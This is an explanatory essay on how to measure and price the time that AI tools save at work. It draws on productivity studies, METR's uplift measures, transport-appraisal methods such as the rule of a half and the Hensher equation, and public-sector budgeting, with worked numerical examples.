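Some studies find that people with AI work more, which would raise output by more than the saved time can explain. Briefly's *AI makes the workday longer and more intense* quotes researchers who studied employees at one company for Harvard Business Review. The employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. The company offered AI subscriptions but did not require people to use them. The researchers warned that the extra work could lead to fatigue and poorer decisions, so an early jump in output might not last.

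Using time diaries from 2004 to 2023, Jiang, Park and colleagues found in *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025) that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025) puts the increase in work at about 3.5 hours a week for somebody moving to a highly exposed job. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI makes an extra hour of work more productive, helps employers monitor staff and weakens workers' bargaining position. But the diaries end soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the study measures exposure by occupation rather than by whether a particular person used AI. It is therefore better evidence about AI-related change in general than about what people do with time that a chatbot saves them.

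A more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests, so most of it came from developers completing more pull requests per working day.

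Anyone calculating the value of AI has to separate gains in output per hour from gains due to longer hours. If a team completes 20% more work and its hours rise by 5%, output per hour is up by about 14% (1.20 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.14). The remaining gain comes from additional labour, even if the employer doesn't pay for it.

The cross-firm experiment found less work outside regular hours, so AI doesn't always add to people's working time. The results may differ because the software company had set a public target, while the experiment mainly gave individuals a tool. But a public target can't explain the result at the company in the Harvard Business Review study, where people chose to take on more work.

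### Steps that AI doesn't speed up

Even workers who want to produce more may not be able to. Suppose a group of officers drafts 100 decisions a week, and a lawyer who has to approve each one can review up to 110. AI cuts drafting time by 20%, which would let the officers draft 125. The lawyer can still approve only 110, so output rises by 10% instead of 25%.

The officers need 40% of their saved time to draft the extra ten decisions. The other 60% has no use in this process. If they draft 125 decisions anyway, the lawyer's backlog grows by 15 a week. Pass-through is therefore 40%, even if every officer is eager to do more. If the lawyer had already been working at full capacity, pass-through would be zero, and a tool that saved the lawyer some time would raise output more than one that made the officers twice as fast.

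Something like this happened at the software company. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and about 50% more as they gained experience. Each reviewer then had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The company reached its target partly by changing the review step, and automated checks soon covered more pull requests than human reviewers did. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

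It isn't clear how much harm the lighter review did. Developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before, which suggests that quality held up over the period. But reviewing code also helps colleagues learn how a system works, and counting pull requests wouldn't reveal a loss of that knowledge. He and colleagues also warn that the size of the gain is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

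The new bottleneck can be in a different department from the one that got the tool. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues that easy-to-use tools shift difficult work to technical, compliance and specialist staff. Its example is a Morgan Stanley tool that writes up client meetings in seconds, a job that used to take advisers 30 minutes. The tool relies on data systems, risk controls and an oversight group. If the oversight group can approve only a few new uses a year, the time advisers save won't speed up those approvals.

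### Time to reorganise

A common reply to these findings is that it is too early to judge. When firms adopt a widely useful technology, they first spend time and money on training, new procedures and new roles. Measured productivity stays flat or dips, and rises only once those investments produce results. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph, and both the Danish researchers and the Bank of Korea use it to interpret their results.

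Some evidence supports this view. Kim's *Bank of Korea report* found that only 9.6% of South Korean companies had adopted AI in 2024, although 51.8% of workers had used it for their jobs by mid-2025. Many of those workers were probably using chatbots within procedures their employers had not changed. Even with strong leadership backing and no limits on AI use, the software company took ten months to reach its target.

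But the later rise isn't guaranteed. Nam (2025), in *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize*, found no statistically significant effect on productivity among South Korean firms even five years after they adopted AI. Adopters spent more on research and moved into new lines of business at first, but this activity faded within two or three years. Much of the study period came before chatbots, so the result may not apply to current tools. In Denmark, even workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbot and offered training had no measurable change in pay or employment after two years, though that may be too soon for a J-curve to turn upwards.

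An organisation should estimate this year's benefits using its current pass-through. It can assume a higher rate for later years if it also includes the cost of raising it. Suppose the benefits office from the start of this section could raise pass-through from 50% to 80% by reorganising how it handles claims. Its output gain would rise from 2% to 3.2%, equivalent to another 24 hours of work a week. At £30 an hour for 45 weeks, that comes to £32,400 a year, so a reorganisation that cost £100,000 would take just over three years to pay for itself.

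## Adjusting for extra use and a changed mix of tasks

People spend some of the time that AI frees on rebound use, which is extra work they take on only because AI has made it quick. Estimates often go wrong because people value this work at the time it would have taken by hand.

Cunningham gives an example from his own job. Suppose he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT review the research literature on some question, which would take him eight hours without it. If the review counts as eight hours of work, he now does about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, and his productivity appears to have doubled. But he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so the reviews are worth less to him than the eight hours of other work they would have displaced. They might be worth seven hours of that work or ten minutes, and he can't work out which from the eight-hour figure.

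He compares this with a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who never bought gold might now spend 1% of her income on gold door handles. Valuing them at the old price, a whole year's income, would make her seem twice as rich, although all she has gained is nicer door handles.

### One department's correction

The Department for Business and Trade tried to correct for rebound use in its Copilot diary. It counted time spent on a task as a loss if staff did the task only because they had Copilot, or if nobody used the result.

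| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After correcting for unused outputs | After also correcting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Drafting hardly changes, because staff had to write those documents anyway. Most of the apparent saving on data analysis disappears.

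This correction probably goes too far because it treats the extra work as worthless. Someone who spends half an hour on an analysis and then uses it presumably thinks it was worth at least that much time. If the staff's own time estimates are right, the average gain on data analysis should therefore lie between 0.6 and 1.7 hours.

### Three measures of uplift

METR separates three things that people can mean when they say how much more productive AI makes them:

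- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a typical pre-AI day's tasks took without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time that today's tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of what a person produces with AI, divided by the value of what she produced in the same time before.

METR's example is a software engineer who works eight hours a day, split evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each per day. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her day evenly, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

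The work she used to do in an eight-hour day would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33% (8 ÷ 6 = 1.33). The work she now does in eight hours would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50% (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5).

The uplift in value depends on what the work is worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so each extra pull request adds less value unless documents increase in proportion. The value of her day rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

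### Why value lies between the other two

The gain in value would also fall between 33% and 50% under many other value functions. With AI, the engineer could do her old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on the same mix of tasks, which would give her 33% more of everything. If she chooses a different mix, she must think it at least as good, so her gain is at least 33%.

The upper limit comes from what she could have done before AI. In a day, she could have produced two-thirds of her present output, in the same mix of one document to two pull requests. She chose to produce four of each instead, so those must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as what she produces now. Her present day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times her old one.

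METR traces this argument to the economist A. A. Konüs, who made it in 1924 about the cost of living. When some prices fall, a statistician can measure the gain by pricing either the basket of goods people used to buy or the basket they buy now. Using the old basket understates the gain, because it ignores that people can buy more of whatever has become cheaper. Using the new basket overstates it, because people would not have chosen that basket at the old prices. In METR's version, tasks replace goods, and the hours each task takes replace prices.

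The argument assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) adds the condition that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. The upper limit depends on this condition because its calculation treated two-thirds of a day's output as worth two-thirds as much as the full day's output.

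The ordering can reverse when people are wrong about where AI helps. Suppose the engineer believes AI speeds up documents, when it speeds up pull requests instead. She moves two hours a day to documents and ends up with six documents and four pull requests. Without AI, that would take ten hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. Under the square-root function, value rises by only 22%. Errors of this kind are plausible, since the developers in METR's early-2025 trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

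METR lists other reasons for a reversal. People may use a slow tool today because they expect to get better with it, and employers may not reward them for the most valuable work. The result can also depend on how researchers divide work into tasks.

### What happens when AI gets much faster

The two limits are close together when AI doubles the speed of one task, and further apart when the speedup is larger. In METR's second example, a document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The engineer still spends half of her day on each kind of task, so her daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each.

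| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The work she now does in a day would have taken 24 hours without AI. She can truthfully say she does three days' work in one, but the value of her work has grown by a factor of only about 2.2.

The gap can be far larger for what METR calls a Cadillac task, which a person does only because AI has made it quick. Such a task adds much less value than the hours it would have taken without AI are worth. The name comes from a comparison with selling Cadillacs at the price of Toyotas. Buyers get a better car, but they don't save the price of a Cadillac, because they wouldn't have paid it.

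Cunningham and Whitfill wrote *Formal Uplift*. One of them started building apps for his own use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first request. Earlier tools had sped up the work, but not enough for him to bother. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes. The two researchers still call the gain in value modest, because he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that the apps were worth little to him compared with the effort of building them. They suspect that tasks like this are common, and that this partly explains why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth has stayed modest.

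Most surveys of time saved measure uplift on new tasks, meaning the work people choose when AI is available. The American survey, for example, asks how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Estimates from chat records have the same bias, because the records contain only tasks that people brought to the AI. METR's early-2025 trial came closer to measuring uplift on old tasks, because its developers did not seem to have changed what they worked on in response to AI. A survey and a trial could therefore produce different estimates even if everyone in both judged time perfectly.

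### How readily one task replaces another

The square root is only one guess about how tasks combine. Economists describe the possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the time needed to do a task falls by 1% compared with other tasks, people do about ε% more of it relative to the others.

At ε = 0, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, so they spend less time on the faster task and spread the time saved over all their tasks. At ε = 1, they keep spending the same share of their time on the faster task, as the engineer did. Above 1, they spend a larger share of their time on it.

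Suppose AI multiplies speed by β on tasks that took a share s of working time before adoption. Output then grows by the factor

((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

The formula is undefined at ε = 1, where the factor is β^s instead. At ε = 0, the formula reduces to Cunningham's lower bound, described earlier.

For a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take 10% of a 40-hour week, or four hours, it gives these results:

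| Elasticity | Output gain if 10% is the share before AI | Weekly hours on the task with AI | Output gain if 10% is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 1.9 | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 4.0 | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 14.3 | 8.7% |

The same speed-up on the same share of the week can raise output by 8.7% or by 40%, depending on the elasticity. In the last column the order is reversed, and a higher elasticity means a smaller gain. If people spend 10% of their time on a task after adopting AI and the elasticity is 2, they must have spent only about 2% on it before, so there was little work for AI to speed up. If the elasticity is 0, they must have spent over a third of their time on it before.

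An analyst who doesn't know the elasticity will probably assume that time shares stay constant and use β^s. The direction of the error then depends on when she measured s. For the worker with an elasticity of 2, the true gain is 40%. The worker's share before AI was 10%, which gives an estimate of 17.5%, and her share with AI is about 36%, which gives 78%. For tasks that people need in fixed proportions, the true gain is 8.7%. The earlier share then gives an estimate that is too high, 17.5%, and the later share gives one that is too low, 3.6%.

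Anyone who knows both shares can calculate the elasticity:

ε = 1 + ln(odds after ÷ odds before) ÷ ln β

Here the odds are the share of time spent on the task divided by the share spent on everything else. If the task's share rises from 10% to 20% after a fivefold speed-up, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, the elasticity is about 1.5, and output grows by about 26%. Without the elasticity, we would know only that the gain lies between 8.7% (the uplift on old tasks) and 80% (the uplift on new tasks).

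The weak point is the assumption that the elasticity stays the same however little time the task takes. Few people swap steel for gold when gold gets 10% cheaper, but many would if gold became cheaper than steel. When the time savings are large, Cunningham therefore prefers to trace how much of a task people do at each amount of time it could take. He guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that can substitute for other work, such as fact-checking and charts that he wouldn't otherwise have made.

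### The rule of a half

Transport economists have the same problem when a faster road attracts extra traffic. Suppose a new road cuts a journey from 15 minutes to 12. People who already made the trip gain three minutes each. People who start making it must gain less, or they would have gone before. Someone willing to travel for up to 13 minutes used to stay at home and now gains one minute. If the new travellers' limits are spread evenly between 12 and 15 minutes, they gain 1.5 minutes on average, half the existing travellers' gain.

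The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025), which guides the appraisal of British transport schemes, turns this into a formula called the rule of a half:

benefit = ½ × (old number + new number) × (old time − new time)

For the engineer whose pull requests take half an hour instead of an hour, the benefit is ½ × (4 + 8) × 0.5, or 3 hours a day. The four pull requests she would have written anyway save her half an hour each, and the four extra ones count for a quarter of an hour each. Ignoring the extra ones would give 2 hours, and counting them at half an hour each would give 4.

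The rule assumes that demand rises in a straight line as the time per task falls. If the number of tasks instead grows faster and faster as each takes less time, the rule overstates the benefit. The engineer's demand curves in this way, and we can calculate the exact area under her curve.

| Daily benefit in hours | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work counts for nothing | 2.0 | 3.2 |
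| Exact area under the demand curve | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Rule of a half | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Extra work counts in full | 4.0 | 16.0 |

(The 41% uplift in value equals 3.3 hours of work at her old speed or 2.3 hours at her new speed, and the 2.8 lies between them.)

The rule overstates the benefit by about 8% for the twofold speed-up and about 50% for the fivefold one. Nellthorp and Hyman (2001), in *Alternatives to the Rule of a Half in Matrix-Based Appraisal*, suggest using it only when the cost of a trip and the number of trips both change by less than 33%, which should keep the error within 10%. In one of their examples, a new estuary crossing cuts the cost of a trip by about 80%, and trips rise from 1,000 to about 6,500. On those figures, the rule overstates the benefit by roughly 28%. Many uses of AI also involve changes above the 33% limit.

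Their remedy is to find out how many trips people would make at intermediate costs and apply the rule to each step separately. If the engineer would write 1.33 pull requests a day at three hours each, splitting the fivefold speed-up into two steps lowers the estimate from 9.6 hours to 7.5, and using four steps lowers it to 6.7.

The rule also fails for trips that nobody could make before, such as journeys on a town's first tram, because there is no old cost to put into the formula. The Department for Transport's *Appraisal Of New Modes* (2025) says the right starting point is the lowest cost at which nobody would travel. It also allows analysts to compare the tram with whatever its passengers did before instead.

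Both ideas apply to AI. Suppose a policy team uses AI to produce 20 literature reviews a month, at five minutes each. Each would take eight hours by hand, and the team wrote none before. Counting the full difference gives a saving of 158 hours a month. Applying the rule of a half with eight hours as the old time gives 79 hours, which is still far too much if nobody would have spent close to eight hours on a review. Suppose the team would have spent up to an hour on the most useful review and only five minutes on the least useful, with the others spread evenly between. The average gain is then 27.5 minutes per review, or about 9 hours a month.

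### METR's survey of speed and value

In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked separately about speed and value. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample, about a quarter were software engineers, and the rest were mostly researchers, founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked three questions about value, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

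An employer who used the speed figure would claim 200% more output, while the same workers' answers about value imply 40% to 100% more. METR expected this gap and was surprised that it wasn't wider. In its example, an academic spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even with no speed-up on the rest of her work, her uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times, though the website may add very little to her research.

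The survey is weak evidence for the size of the gain. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average.

Respondents also seem to have found the questions hard. METR designed two of the value questions to have matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. METR's own staff, who knew about the early-2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined.

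METR also examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold or greater increase on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two and was confident that both had exaggerated. It had doubts about two more. One seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It couldn't judge the remaining two.

The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The same people gave all three figures at once, so the figures reflect beliefs about the trend, not measurements of it.

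### When new work is worth a lot

Tasks that people take on only because AI has made them faster can still be valuable. If nobody did a task when it took eight hours, we can infer only that it was worth less than eight hours of work. If it was worth six hours and now takes five minutes, the gain is almost six hours.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Some of this work sounds like Cadillac tasks, including what they called nice-to-have dashboards, but it also included tests, documentation and experiments that had been too expensive to run by hand. One researcher had many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem. If one of twenty cheap experiments leads to a better product, it can be worth many times what the other nineteen cost, and hours saved don't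 measure that value.

Past behaviour is a poor guide to value in at least two situations. One is when people lacked the skill. A back-end engineer at Anthropic used Claude to build a complex user interface that he or she could not have built alone in time, so we can infer little about its value from the engineer not having built one earlier. The other is when the benefit goes to colleagues. Suppose an engineer never spent six hours writing an automated test because her manager judged her on new features, even though the test would have saved ten colleagues two hours each. The test was always worth 20 hours to the company, and AI only made it quick enough for her to write.

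The 27% needs some caution because the respondents work for the company that makes the tool and their answers weren't anonymous. The answer options may also have raised the figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five bands, the lowest being 0–20%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, a workforce that did no new work would have produced a figure of 10%.

### Finding out what people would have done anyway

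The simplest method is to ask people whether the work would have been done without AI. Anthropic's question uses the wording "no one would have done it", which excludes work that a colleague would have picked up. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much the work was worth, so it helps to also ask for the longest time the person would have spent on it without AI. If the answer is 40 minutes and the task took 10 with AI, the gain is 30 minutes, however long the task would have taken by hand. People may find this easier to answer than how long an unfamiliar job would have taken them, but it is still a guess. METR recommends asking managers too, because they are closer to decisions about what the work is worth.

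Cunningham proposes deliberately slowing down the AI to see which tasks people drop, a test that doesn't rely on anyone's guess. Suppose staff request 100 background summaries a week, each of which would take two hours by hand. In randomly selected weeks, the employer makes them solve CAPTCHAs before each answer. Requests fall to 40 a week when the puzzles take five minutes and to 10 when they take fifteen.

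Sixty of the summaries were therefore worth less than five minutes each. Applying the rule of a half to each step gives ½ × (100 + 40) × 5 plus ½ × (40 + 10) × 10, or 600 minutes. The last ten summaries are worth more than fifteen minutes each, but AI can't save more than two hours on any of them, so they add at most another 1,050 minutes. The weekly benefit is therefore between about 10 and 27.5 hours, whereas multiplying 100 summaries by two hours each would have given 200 hours.

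Puzzles work better than a plain wait, because people can do something else during a wait and so lose less time than its length suggests. The test wastes staff time, so it should be short and cover only a few people. It also measures what a summary is worth only to the person who asks for it, so it would miss any benefit to colleagues.

An employer can also compare how people with and without the tool divide their time among tasks. If it assigns the tool at random, a difference in task mix is probably due to the tool, and the two sets of time shares give the limits and the elasticity described above. The task categories have to be narrow, because a translator may spend the same share of her week on "translation" as before while switching to texts that AI handles well, a problem that METR also sees in Anthropic's national estimate. Her time sheet would show no change in the mix, and the speed-up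 on the texts she now chooses would look like a speed-up on all her old work.

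## Choosing a price for an hour saved

An employer that knows how many hours its staff save still has to decide what an hour is worth. Most calculations use pay, because payroll data are easy to get. But several other prices are possible, and they measure benefits to different people.

Suppose a benefits officer earns £23 an hour before tax and costs her employer £30 an hour including pension contributions, payroll taxes and paid leave. An AI assistant saves her four hours a month.

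| Price of an hour | Example | Whose benefit it measures | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | £23 | The employer's | It pays for fewer hours, but its other staff costs stay the same |
| Full employment cost | £30 | The employer's | It cuts a post or avoids filling one |
| Value of extra output | £24 | The employer's and the public's | She uses the hour to do more work |
| Value of leisure | £10 | The officer's | She rests or goes home early |
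| Market price of the task | £45 | The employer's | It would otherwise have paid a contractor |
| Payment to give the tool up | £5 | The officer's | Somebody wants to know what the tool is worth to its users |

(The £5 supposes that she would give up the assistant for £20 a month.)

These prices are alternatives, so they can't be added together for the same hour. If the officer goes home early on full pay, her employer gains nothing and she gains £10.

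Full employment cost is often a fair estimate of the value of extra output, because employers tend to hire until another hour of work brings in only about what it costs. *How Should Business Travel Time Savings be Valued?* (Wardman, Batley and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons why this estimate can be too low. A firm with few competitors may hold back production to keep its prices up, so an hour that costs £30 might produce goods that customers value at £40. National surveys of labour costs also tend to leave out office space and support staff.

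### What free time is worth to a worker

Mackie, Jara-Diaz and Fowkes, in *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation*, trace the theory to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1965 that people need time as well as money to get what they want. A home-cooked meal, for example, takes both ingredients and an hour in the kitchen. Someone who can choose how long she works could spend an hour of free time earning instead, so she will adjust her working hours until an hour of free time is worth as much to her as her hourly wage.

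Becker left out whether people like their work. Suppose a woman takes home £20 an hour but finds her last hour of work each day unpleasant enough that she would pay £4 to avoid the unpleasantness. Working that hour leaves her only £16 better off, so an hour of leisure is worth £16 to her.

In 1971 DeSerpa added that some activities take a minimum amount of time, however much people would like to shorten them. In his theory,

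value of saving an hour = value of an hour of leisure − value of an hour spent on the activity itself

If the same woman would pay £10 to avoid the unpleasantness of an hour of expense claims, a tool that gives her that hour as free time is worth £26 to her (£16 + £10). If the tool instead takes over an hour of design work that she enjoys and values at £5, it is worth only £11 (£16 − £5). Neither figure matches her wage. People with fixed hours can't trade leisure for pay, which is another reason the value of an hour saved can differ from the wage.

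Richer people will usually pay more for free time. The Department for Transport uses national averages for time outside work, because individual values would steer investment towards wealthy areas. An employer that priced free time at each person's wage would have the same problem with AI, since a tool that let directors go home early would seem more valuable than one that did the same for cleaners.

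### How transport appraisal prices working time

Transport economists have been pricing saved working time since the 1960s, when governments wanted to know whether new motorways were worth building. Most have used the cost-saving approach, which values an hour at the gross wage plus the other costs of employing someone. Batley (2015), in *The Hensher equation*, lists its five assumptions:

- Competition in the markets for labour and goods makes the cost of an hour's work equal to the value of its output.
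- Employers can use saved time in pieces of any size.
- All the saved time becomes work.
- Employees do no work while they travel.
- Employees dislike travelling exactly as much as they dislike working.

The Hensher equation drops the last three. It grew out of work by David Hensher in the 1970s, and its usual form is

value of an hour saved = (1 − r − pq) × MPL + MPF + (1 − r) × VW + r × VL

The terms can be adapted to AI as follows. The right-hand column is an adaptation, not an established method.

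| Term | Business travel | Adaptation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of saved time that becomes leisure | Share that staff take as rest or free time |
| p | Share of saved time in which the traveller would have been working | Share in which doing the task by hand had a second use, such as learning about a case |
| q | Productivity of work on the journey, compared with the workplace | Value of that second use, compared with ordinary work |
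| MPL | Value of the output from one more hour of work | The same |
| MPF | Value of extra output because the traveller is less tired | Value of extra output because the worker is less tired |
| VW | Employee's gain from an hour of work instead of travel | Employee's gain from an hour of other work instead of the old task |
| VL | Employee's gain from an hour of leisure instead of travel | Employee's gain from an hour of leisure instead of the old task |

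A Strategy Unit paper on the High Speed 2 railway groups the MPL and MPF terms as the employer's gain and the VW and VL terms as the employee's.

The equation can give a much lower value than the cost-saving approach. Wardman and colleagues report a 2009 study of British rail travellers in which r was 0.52, p was 0.41 and q was 0.97. That makes 1 − r − pq about 0.08, so an employer gets roughly five minutes of extra work from each hour that a faster train saves, while the cost-saving approach would count all sixty. The gap is smaller for drivers because they can do little work on the road. With figures from a 1994 study of British car travel, a simplified version of the equation gives £10.80 an hour, compared with £17.93 under the cost-saving approach.

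Those results suggest that employers should pay far less than the full cost of an hour to save one. But in three studies that compared the methods directly, using employers' answers, employees' answers or employees' actual choices, companies appeared willing to pay an average of 9% more than the cost-saving value. Wardman and colleagues' preferred version of the equation gave only 64% of that value. One possible reason for the gap is that the equation doesn't count the hotel bill a faster journey can save or the second meeting it can make room for.

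Economists disagree about whether to keep the cost-saving approach. Mackie and colleagues argue that it makes sense to keep it because its errors largely cancel out. Wardman and colleagues consider it unsuitable for people travelling to meetings. The Department for Transport now bases its values for these travellers on what businesses would pay, although it found that the old approach had given fairly similar figures. It kept the cost-saving approach for professional drivers, whose travel is their work.

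Critics had objected that the old approach ignored people who work on trains. But according to Dekker, Stead and Batley, in *Worthwhile Use of Travel Time and Applications in the United Kingdom*, the survey behind the new values found that being able to work or go online made little or no difference to those values. Respondents may not have connected the survey's hypothetical choices with their real journeys. The department's May 2025 guidance still tells analysts to test values 25% higher and 25% lower. An estimate of AI time savings that prices an hour at exactly £30 should be tested across at least as wide a range.

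### The Hensher equation with AI numbers

Consider again the benefits office where AI saves 50 officers a total of 100 hours a week. They put 50 of those hours into useful work and take 25 as rest or free time. The other 25 go to new AI-related chores and to gaps too short to use. The Hensher equation has no term for such losses, so the adaptation needs one, u, which is 0.25 here. The other values are assumptions for the sake of the example:

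- r is 0.25, the share that officers take as rest or free time.
- p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, because drafting letters by hand also taught officers something about their cases.
- MPL is £24, since an extra hour is worth 80% of the usual £30.
- MPF is zero.
- VW is £2 and VL is £10.

The gain in output is (1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.05) × £24, or £10.80 per hour saved. The officers' own gain is 0.75 × £2 + 0.25 × £10, or £4. An hour saved is therefore worth £14.80, about half the cost of employing an officer for an hour.

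The answer depends heavily on what the extra work is worth. If an hour spent on the backlog were worth £60 to claimants and the public, the total would be £31, so pricing an hour saved at £30 would be about right after all.

The share 1 − r − u is the office's pass-through of 50%, and the £24 already includes the lower productivity of the extra work. Multiplying the £14.80 by pass-through again would count the same losses twice.

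### Can many small savings be added up?

The cost-saving approach values sixty one-minute savings the same as one saved hour. In transport, critics of this practice argue that people can't do anything with a spare minute and may not even notice it. The same objection applies to an AI assistant that saves two minutes on each of a dozen emails.

Mackie and colleagues reply that a benefit can be real even if nobody notices it, as when a shopper unknowingly goes to a slightly cheaper supermarket. They also describe Fowkes's argument about time that is useful only in blocks. Suppose people need at least five minutes to do anything worthwhile, and their spare time before a fixed appointment is spread evenly between zero and five minutes. A new road then saves everyone one minute. Four people out of five still have too little time to use. The fifth, who already had at least four minutes, now has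 enough for a five-minute activity. Five minutes for one person in five averages one minute each, the same as if everyone could use the minute they saved.

The argument depends on spare time being evenly spread. Suppose a manager needs 15 minutes to make progress on a report, but the gaps between her meetings never last more than five minutes. Adding three minutes to each gap still doesn't give her enough time. But a caseworker with a queue of claims can start the next one as soon as she finishes the last, so her small savings add up to extra claims by the end of the day.

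Surveys don't settle whether small time savings should be priced at a different rate. Respondents asked about a small delay quickly see the harm, but they may not see what they could do with a small saving. Daly, Tsang and Rohr (2013), in *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-Business Travel*, reviewed the policies of eleven governments and the survey evidence. They concluded that hypothetical choices have shortcomings as a guide to the value of small savings, and they saw a strong case for looking again at people's actual choices. The Department for Transport requires analysts to report separately savings of under two minutes, two to five minutes and over five minutes, but it prices them all at the same rate because it has found no evidence for different ones.

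Measurement error is a more serious problem for AI than for roads. If 10,000 people each save one second, and each measurement is typically off by a second in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by only about 1%. But errors in AI surveys are often in the same direction. If a worker believes she saves two minutes per email but forgets that writing the request takes one, her total for a thousand emails is still twice what it should be.

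An employer should therefore add up small savings where staff have a queue of work, and check whether staff can use those savings where meetings or appointments break up the day. If its pass-through figure already excludes gaps too short to use, the employer shouldn't discount small savings again.

### Savings that lower a budget

Freed time alone is not what HM Treasury calls a cash-releasing saving, because an employer pays the same salaries whether a letter takes 12 minutes or 10. The employer's budget falls only if it cuts something it pays for, such as posts, overtime or outside contracts.

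At £30 an hour for 45 weeks, the benefits office's 100 hours a week come to £135,000 a year. Its spending might change as follows:

| What the office does | Change in yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Keeps its staff and decides more claims | None |
| Ends 20 hours a week of overtime at £35 an hour | −£31,500 |
| Leaves one full-time vacancy unfilled | −£54,000 |
| Ends a contract for typing letters | −£25,000 |

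The 100 hours equal two and a half full-time posts, but they come from 50 people who each save two hours. To do without even one post, managers have to divide its work among the other staff and recover some of the time that staff now spend resting or lose between tasks. If a finance director cuts two and a half posts from next year's budget based on a survey of time saved, the remaining staff may not be able to keep up.

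Deciding more claims at the same cost is still a benefit. *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025) separates budgetary efficiency, or how cheaply an organisation buys staff and equipment, from operational efficiency, or how much service it gets out of them. AI that speeds up letters improves operational efficiency but may not improve budgetary efficiency. In any large public-sector total, including the UK government's figure of £45 billion a year, only the part that releases cash can pay for tax cuts or new hospitals.

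A saving in one budget can also raise costs in another. In an example from Hoskins, a police force uses AI to write witness statements, which saves officers time. If the statements are less accurate, prosecutors spend longer checking them and courts deal with more challenges. The force could report a cash-releasing saving while the justice system as a whole spent more.

Mackie and colleagues recommend a lower price for released labour when unemployment is high, because people who lose their jobs may not find equally productive work.

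### Gains that public-sector statistics miss

Even a real gain may not appear in official statistics. The ONS, for example, has assumed that policing output grows as fast as inputs.

Suppose AI frees 5% of a police force's working time, and the force either uses all of it for patrols and investigations or employs 5% fewer people:

| Decision | Actual service | Measured output | Measured productivity |
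|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all staff and do more police work | About 5% more | No change | No change |
| Employ 5% fewer staff and do the same work | No change | Falls | No change |

Actual productivity rises by about 5% in both cases, but the statistics show no improvement in either, and in the second they show the force producing less. Buying AI licences would raise measured output even if nobody used them, because the licences count as an input.

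Counting activities works better for a benefits office, because the count rises when staff decide more claims. But it still misses clearer letters or fairer decisions unless someone adjusts it for quality. Flat public-sector productivity is therefore weak evidence that AI has failed. To find out whether it has, a department has to keep its own records of what its staff produce.

### Average wages and expert rates

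In a study of 100,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic matched each task to an occupation and multiplied the estimated time the task would take without AI by that occupation's average wage. The median was $54 per conversation, which Anthropic described as the cost of hiring an expert to do the work. Management tasks averaged $133 and food preparation tasks $8.

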